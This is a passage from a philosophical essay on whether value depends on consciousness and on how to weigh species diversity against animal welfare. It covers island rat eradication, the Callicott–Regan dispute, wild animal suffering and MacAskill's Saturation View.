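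One can reply that the example gives us a reason to care about the aliens without giving us a reason to stop caring about ourselves. If their process is as good as consciousness, then their toothaches may be as bad as ours, and ours are still as bad as they were. The example does weaken the claim that value needs consciousness, since a universe with only these aliens would have value. But defenders of that claim could widen it to cover anything close enough to consciousness, which would presumably still exclude Bostrom's society of programs.

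In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer makes the most radical proposal, that morality should stop relying on experience altogether. He complains that philosophers rely on it to settle which creatures matter, while disagreeing widely about what it is and which animals have it. He compares this to past appeals to the will of God. People agreed that they had to obey God's will but disagreed about what it was, so questions about what they ought to do became questions about what God wanted.

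His argument begins with materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes. Experience doesn't seem like that from the inside. A pain seems to have a raw feel that no description of brain cells could capture. A materialist can therefore say one of two things:

1. Nothing physical could have such a feel, so experience in this sense doesn't exist and only seems to. Then it can't make anything good or bad.
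2. Experience exists but is a physical process, and is quite different from how it seems when we attend to it.

In the second case, introspection misleads us. The main reason for thinking that pain is bad in a special way is that its badness seems obvious when we attend to it. Kammerer sees no good reason to trust introspection about pain's importance if it is wrong about what pain is. There may also be no sharp line between physical processes that are experiences and those that aren't, in which case experience can't sharply divide the creatures that matter from the rest.

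Kammerer doesn't think this would be a disaster for animals, because they would still have desires that people could frustrate. But he warns against looking for another single property that separates creatures that matter from those that don't, and he expects an ethics without sentience to change some of our judgements.

Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer, but Kammerer (2024) maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* that the threat remains. One weakness in Kammerer's argument is that people can be wrong about what something is but right that it is bad. Chemists once wrongly believed that heat was an invisible fluid, but they were right that it was bad to touch fire. Similarly, a distinction can be important even if its boundary is vague. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but the difference between a four-year-old and a forty-year-old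 matters a great deal.

Kammerer mentions surgery. Under anaesthetic, a patient's brain may still enter states very like pain, but we hardly worry about them because the patient feels nothing. Suppose a surgeon leaves out the anaesthetic and gives one drug to stop the patient moving and another to stop her remembering the operation. This is obviously terrible, even though nobody will ever notice. Kammerer can explain why, since the patient desperately wants the operation to stop, and a desire can matter whether or not it feels like anything.

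But a Vulcan on the same table could feel no pain and still want the operation to stop just as much, because she judged it a mistake. Most people would think the human patient's hour far worse than the Vulcan's. The two desires are equally strong, so the difference must lie in how the operation feels. Kammerer could answer that this judgement comes from introspection, which he has told us not to trust, but he would then have to say the patient is mistaken about how bad her hour was.

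## Choosing between species and conscious lives

Conservationists poison rats to save species of seabird, and many people who dislike cruelty approve. The rats can suffer, as can individual seabirds, but a species can't. Anyone who values both species and conscious lives has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Poison on the islands

Ships have carried rats, cats and goats to islands all over the world, where many native birds nest on the ground and have no defence against them. Islands make up about 5 per cent of the Earth's land but account for 61 per cent of extinctions since the 1500s. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts since 1872 to remove introduced animals from 998 islands (*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, 2022). More than half targeted rats, and people used poison in 95 per cent of the successful rat eradications. The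 overall success rate was 88 per cent, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reached again.

Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, found that 236 native animal species had benefited from 251 eradications on 181 islands, and that seven had suffered. Four species, including the island fox and Cook's petrel, moved to a lower category of extinction risk. The evidence is thinner than these totals suggest, because only 22 studies, covering 63 species, documented specific responses. But Jones and colleagues think they probably missed many benefits because of poor monitoring.

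Poison kills other animals too. On Hawadax Island in Alaska, 320 glaucous-winged gulls died after eating bait or dead rats. Within a year, the number of gulls and nests there had grown at least tenfold. This growth was excellent for the gull population but did not benefit the 320 gulls that died.

Both reviews measure success in species, populations and islands. We can make a rough estimate of the number of animals killed from the area people have cleared of rats, about 95,000 hectares. If ten rats lived on each hectare, which is only a guess, nearly a million died, most of them from poisons that take days to work.

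The compassionate conservation movement objects to this. *What is Compassionate Conservation?*, a page from the University of Technology Sydney, lists the movement's principles: do no harm, individuals matter, inclusivity and peaceful coexistence. Inclusivity means that a wild animal has intrinsic value whether it is common or rare, native or introduced. Wallach (2018), in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, warns that the urgency of preventing extinctions can drive conservationists to act without enough thought. According to The Wire, Wallach and colleagues also complain that some programmes don't justify their aims or check whether native species recover. Better monitoring would answer that complaint, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks killing the rats is wrong in itself.

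Conservationists have replied sharply to compassionate conservation. Just Conservation's *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* argues that the damage to nature is systemic, so conservation must focus on species, ecosystems and the people who depend on them. Hayward (2019) accuses the movement of focusing arbitrarily on mammals, proposing ineffective solutions and lacking compassion.

The last charge makes more sense given what the introduced animals do. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice gnaw albatross chicks to death over several nights. Someone who refuses to kill the mice leaves the chicks to be eaten. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* calls such situations tragic because animals will be harmed whichever policy a conservationist chooses. It argues that compassion itself may lead her to choose a harmful policy.

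Wallach (2020) replies in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* that the critics' objections express human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a separate and higher moral status. The charge has some merit, since nobody suggests poisoning the people on an island, even if they eat many birds. Coghan and Cardilini also find in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate* that critics keep repeating faulty objections. But the argument from tragedy doesn't depend on human exceptionalism, because it compares mice with chicks.

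If the suffering of chicks justifies the poison, it does so equally when the bird is common, so this argument doesn't depend on the value of species. But conservationists choose islands largely because the birds there are rare, so most of them must think that a species' survival has value beyond the lives of its members.

### Callicott, Regan and the deer

Philosophers had this argument decades earlier. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), Callicott argued that Leopold's land ethic and the movement to free animals from suffering were separate and probably incompatible. He thought that shooting some deer might be morally required where deer are destroying their surroundings. In his view, a honey bee has a stronger claim on us than a rabbit because its work is critical to the ecological community, even though the rabbit has the more complex mind. He described farm animals as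 living artefacts and said a herd of cattle was at least as ruinous to a landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles.

Callicott also wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer is "inversely proportional to the population of the species". Taken literally, this means that each member of a species with $N$ members is worth $c/N$, where $c$ is the same for every species. The whole species is then worth

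$$N\times\frac{c}{N}=c,$$

whatever its numbers. If hunters shoot half the deer in the world, the survivors double in value and nothing has been lost. A loss occurs only when the last one dies.

Callicott applied the same logic to people, and suggested there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. With eight billion people alive, his formula would make one member of a species down to its last hundred worth 80 million of us. He may not have meant it so exactly, but he cited with some sympathy the writer Edward Abbey, who said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake. Callicott thought the misanthropy of environmentalists showed how seriously they took the rest of nature.

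Tom Regan thought this monstrous. He argued that many animals are *subjects-of-a-life*, meaning roughly that they have desires, memories and feelings, and a life that goes well or badly for them. He held that nobody may override their rights merely to benefit a larger whole. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2011) writes that there is abundant reason to think birds are subjects-of-a-life, and that fish may be. In his view, rarity gives an animal no extra rights, so the last two members of a species have the same claim to life as two rats. In 1983 he condemned the land ethic's disregard for individuals as "environmental fascism", according to Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment*.

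In *'Back Together Again' Again*, Callicott (1998) calls his own earlier essay "infamous" and repudiates many of its conclusions, though he still thinks the distinction behind it is basically right. In his revised theory, duties come from belonging to communities. People belong to families, nations and humanity as well as to the community of living things, and joining a larger community doesn't cancel their duties to the smaller ones. He later added two rules for conflicts between duties. Duties to closer communities come first, except that strong interests take priority over weak ones. Under these rules, nobody may shoot a man to save a snake, but loggers may have to find other jobs to save an ancient forest.

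This revision protects humans, because other humans are close to them, but not a wild deer or an island rat that threatens the community it lives in. Regan could fairly say that Callicott had given up environmental fascism only towards his own species. Callicott could reply that Regan's equal rights have strange results too. Callicott thinks it repugnant even to wonder whether a dog or a child should go overboard when a lifeboat is sinking and one of them must.

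Dale Jamieson proposed a compromise in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998), arguing that concern for animals is consistent with strong environmental commitments. As Callicott explains it, creatures that can suffer or enjoy their lives have primary value, while forests and species have derivative value because creatures like us value them for their own sake. Jamieson allows that derivative value sometimes outweighs primary value. He claims that Churchill moved works of art out of London during the war with resources that could have saved lives, and he doesn't condemn this. Callicott found the approach promising but asked how we can tell when derivative value should outweigh primary value, and he didn't think anyone had worked that out.

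### What wild lives are like

If an eradication kills a million rats, most of them would have died of hunger, disease or predation within a year or two anyway. The eradication also prevents the births of their descendants, which would have died in similar ways. If rats' lives are mostly good, this prevents a vast number of good lives, but if they are mostly bad, it may prevent more suffering than the eradication causes.

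In a passage from his 1980 essay, quoted by the blogger KBJ (2009), Callicott says that animals on factory farms and in laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predation, disease, starvation and cold. He concluded that factory farming is wrong because it turns living things into machines, not because it causes pain. Somebody who cares mainly about pain could instead conclude that nature is about as bad as a factory farm.

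The strongest reason to suspect this is that most animals have far more young than can survive. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs over their lives. In a stable population, two of the offspring on average live to replace their parents and 9,998 die young. If a full frog's life is worth 100 and an early death is worth $-1$, the total is

$$2\times100-9{,}998\times1=-9{,}798.$$

The total is positive only if an early death is at most about 0.02 worse than nothing. That may well be true, since many of the 9,998 die as eggs or newly hatched tadpoles and perhaps feel little or nothing.

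Biology alone doesn't settle whether nature contains more suffering or enjoyment. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version left the question open.

If suffering exceeds enjoyment, someone who counts only welfare has to rank the wild world below the lifeless one. She may also have to welcome the paving of a rainforest, if it spares enough animals a short and painful life. But having more species need not make things worse, because welfare depends on how many animals there are and how they live. An albatross lays a single egg at a time and may live for fifty years, while a rat has large litters and most of the young die early. Replacing rats with albatrosses might therefore be good for welfare as well as variety, although it could be bad for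 the squid and fish that albatrosses eat, if they feel anything.

Many people find the case for paving rainforests repellent even if they accept its estimate of suffering. Some of them presumably think a rainforest has value apart from what its animals feel.

### Three ways to count both

The simplest way to combine species diversity and welfare is to rank worlds by one and use the other only to break ties. If welfare comes first, extinctions almost never matter, because two worlds almost never contain exactly the same amount of welfare. If species diversity comes first, saving one species of louse would justify any amount of torture.

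It is tempting to relax the rule so that variety decides whenever welfare is roughly equal. But suppose that a difference of less than 5 counts as a tie:

| World | Welfare | Species |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 96 | 2,000 |
| C | 92 | 3,000 |

B beats A, because their welfare is roughly equal and B has more species. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a welfare difference of 8 is too large to ignore. The relaxed rule therefore can't rank the three worlds.

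Another approach weighs the two values against each other. Give each world a score $S$ for the variety of its species and a score $W$ for the welfare of its sentient creatures. If variety has weight $w$, the value of the world is

$$V=wS+(1-w)W.$$

Take the wild world and the insentient living world, and suppose that suffering slightly exceeds enjoyment among wild animals. The scores here are invented:

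| World | $S$ | $W$ | $V$ if $w=\tfrac14$ | $V$ if $w=\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild world | 100 | −30 | 2.5 | 35 |
| Insentient living world | 60 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The wild world is better than the world without animals if variety's weight, $w$, is more than $3/7$, or about 43 per cent, and worse if it is less. People who agree on every fact about the two worlds can still disagree about whether $w$ should be above or below that number.

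The result depends as much on how we measure variety as on how much weight we give it. The scores above are suited to a species count that leaves out most microbes. If we instead measure variety by the length of the branches on the evolutionary tree, animals add much less to it, and the insentient living world might score 95. Variety would then need at least 86 per cent of the weight for the wild world to win. An ecologist who chooses a measure for practical reasons could therefore unknowingly settle a moral question.

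People can still weigh species against conscious lives without an exact exchange rate. Someone choosing between two jobs can tell when one offer is clearly better, even if she can't say how many pounds an hour of free time is worth to her. But unless the value of variety has an upper limit, weighing implies that enough plant species could make up for any amount of torture, which many people would reject.

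The remaining approach counts variety only among conscious lives. On this view, the planet with a million kinds of slime is no better than the planet with one alga. A species matters to the extent that its members have experiences unlike those of other creatures. A bat that finds its way by echoes adds something that a mouse doesn't, and an octopus, with most of its nerve cells in its arms, may add a great deal. The thousand species of green beetle add almost nothing if they all have the same experiences, or none. This approach doesn't call for sacrificing conscious creatures to save plants for the plants' own sake, and it still explains why it might be sad if every conscious creature were alike.

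### Is a second copy worth as much?

The nineteenth-century philosopher Brentano thought that the arrangement of good things could add to their value. Roderick Chisholm, who developed Brentano's ideas, described a principle called *bonum variationis*, the good of variety. Under this principle, combining two different goods is better than combining two similar ones, other things being equal. Suppose that looking at a beautiful painting is exactly as good as listening to a beautiful piece of music. Looking at the painting and then listening to the music would be better than looking at the painting and then at an identical copy. We must also assume that the second look is as enjoyable as the first, because otherwise boredom would explain the difference.

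Chisholm's principle is easiest to accept within one person's life. To apply it to different people, we can imagine two computers running the same happy mind. Before asking whether the second copy adds as much value as the first, we have to ask whether it adds an experience at all. In a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they shared one, torturing an exact copy of somebody already being tortured would add no pain, and in a universe so large that every possible experience occurs somewhere, torturing anyone would add no pain.

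So there are probably two happy minds. Most theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people in them, count both fully. *The Saturation View* (2026) doesn't. This Forethought draft, by the philosopher William MacAskill and based on work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, people have excellent lives that differ in almost every way. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

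Two principles that sound harmless imply that he is wrong. Under Pareto, a world is improved by making somebody better off and nobody worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of the best-off person, the resulting world would be better than Variety by Pareto. It would also have exactly the same levels of welfare as Homogeneity, so the two would be equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety, and anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the principles in its general form.

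MacAskill gives up both, and keeps versions that apply only when the kinds of lives stay the same. One reason is that an exact replica of Michelangelo's *David* seems to add less to the world than the original did, and the same may be true of lives. Another is that most of us, given an extremely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one, even if we could never get bored. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too.

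On his view, each new life adds less when there are already many others like it. A simplified formula shows how this works. Let $x$ be the total welfare of all the lives of one kind, and let $K$ be the most that any one kind can contribute:

$$v(x)=\frac{x}{1+x/K}.$$

Suppose $K$ is 1,000 and every life has a welfare of 1. Ten identical lives are worth 9.9, almost as much as ten different ones. A million identical lives are worth only 999. But a million lives divided equally among a thousand kinds are worth 500,000, and would still be worth about 474,000 if each had a welfare of only 0.9. (In the full theory, similar kinds also overlap, so changing the colour of someone's curtains doesn't create a new kind of life.)

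This differs from the older variable value theories described in *Population Ethics*, which value small populations roughly by their total welfare and large ones roughly by their average. On these theories, an extra life adds less value as the population grows, even if that life is unlike any other.

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must sometimes accept such changes. He adds that the same complaint would apply within a life, since a person's Tuesday self could object to getting a merely wonderful moment when he could have had that person's best one.

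The reply about art and nature is good, but the comparison with a single life is weaker. Someone who chooses a varied life lives all of it and remembers it. Nobody in Variety lives all its lives, and an individual there may never know how different the others are. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life. Anyone who doesn't accept this has less reason to infer that variety across many lives is valuable from its value within one life.

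The view also seems unfair to the duplicates. Suppose there are a million copies of one person, and a fire threatens a hundred of them in one building and two people unlike anyone else in another. By the formula, saving the hundred adds about 0.0001 to the world's value, and saving the two adds about 2. Yet each of the hundred enjoys her life as much as either of the two, and would lose as much by dying. She could reasonably ask why it should count against her that someone on the other side of the planet has the same thoughts. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly argues that an impartial observer would delight in a new happy person however many similar minds there were.

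MacAskill could reply that the formula ranks worlds and doesn't determine what we owe to people who need rescuing, so someone could accept it and still save the hundred. He also expects the effect to be tiny until there are extremely large numbers of near-copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions, so it would be negligible for identical twins. But it would matter in a future full of digital minds, the case he designed the view for.

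Suffering is a worse problem. If pain saturates as happiness does, and a million copies of someone are already suffering, torturing another hundred copies makes the world only 0.0001 worse. A single mildly pleasant life of a new kind could outweigh that harm. MacAskill considers letting suffering add up without limit while happiness remains capped, but then even a minuscule chance of enough misery would outweigh the near certainty of a utopia. He regards this difficulty with suffering as the strongest argument against his view.

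A version of Bostrom's point about a very large universe also applies here. If every kind of happy life already exists an infinite number of times somewhere, every kind has reached its upper limit, and nothing we do can add an ordinary amount of value. MacAskill prefers to answer this by allowing infinitely small amounts of value, so that a new happy life would still be a tiny improvement.

A major attraction of the view for philosophers is that it can avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than a large population of excellent ones. MacAskill avoids it by assuming that barely good lives can cover only a small part of the range of possible experience, so no number of them can match a world of varied and excellent lives. He admits that he makes this assumption partly because it gives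 the right result. That is a respectable way to build a theory, but it means the theory can't be independent evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion.

Someone can also dislike a monotonous future without holding any theory of this kind. A commenter in the forum discussion *Population ethics and the value of variety* thinks we are entitled not to want the same happy hour repeated for eternity, simply because we may have preferences about the future. This view needs fewer philosophical assumptions, but it gives someone who would prefer the repetition no reason to want variety.

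Valuing variety among conscious lives gives only modest support to eradicating rats from the islands. Rats live almost everywhere, so clearing them from an island wouldn't remove their kind of experience from the world. But the last members of a rare seabird species probably feel much as their more common relatives do, so saving them wouldn't add much variety. The case for protection is stronger for animals with no close relatives, such as the platypus, which finds its food partly by sensing electric fields.

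MacAskill thinks that a future with many kinds of joyful human life, but nothing like the minds of aliens or AIs, would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. On this view, humans would be well worth keeping, but so would whales and bats, and a new kind of conscious machine might add more value than another billion humans.

### Ranking the five worlds

The human world is the hardest to rank, because people affect the lives of so many other animals. We kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many live in crowded sheds. If their suffering outweighs everything good in human and other animal lives, the human world is worse than the lifeless one when judged by welfare alone.

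This example of the mixed view gives variety and welfare equal weight and keeps the earlier scores for the wild world and the insentient living world. It assigns the human world 90 for variety, since people have driven some species extinct, and 20 for welfare, for an average of 55. The human world would stay ahead of the wild world unless its welfare score fell to −20 or below. The lifeless world and the unconscious machine world both score 0.

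| Standard | Ranking, best first | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Human and machine worlds tied; wild; insentient living; lifeless | An outside observer can learn from all five, and the machines go on making discoveries as fast as people do |
| Species variety | Wild; human; insentient living; lifeless and machine worlds tied | We count species, people have destroyed fewer than animals add, and machines are not species |
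| Sentient welfare, if wild lives are mostly bad | Human; lifeless, insentient living and machine worlds tied; wild | Good human lives outweigh the suffering of wild and farmed animals |
| Sentient welfare, if wild lives are mostly good | Human; wild; the other three tied | Good human lives outweigh farm suffering and the loss of wild animals |
| Mixed view, with equal weights | Human; wild; insentient living; lifeless and machine worlds tied | The invented scores above, with wild lives slightly bad on balance |
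| Variety among conscious lives | Human; wild; the other three tied | Lives are mostly good, and people add more kinds of good experience than they destroy |
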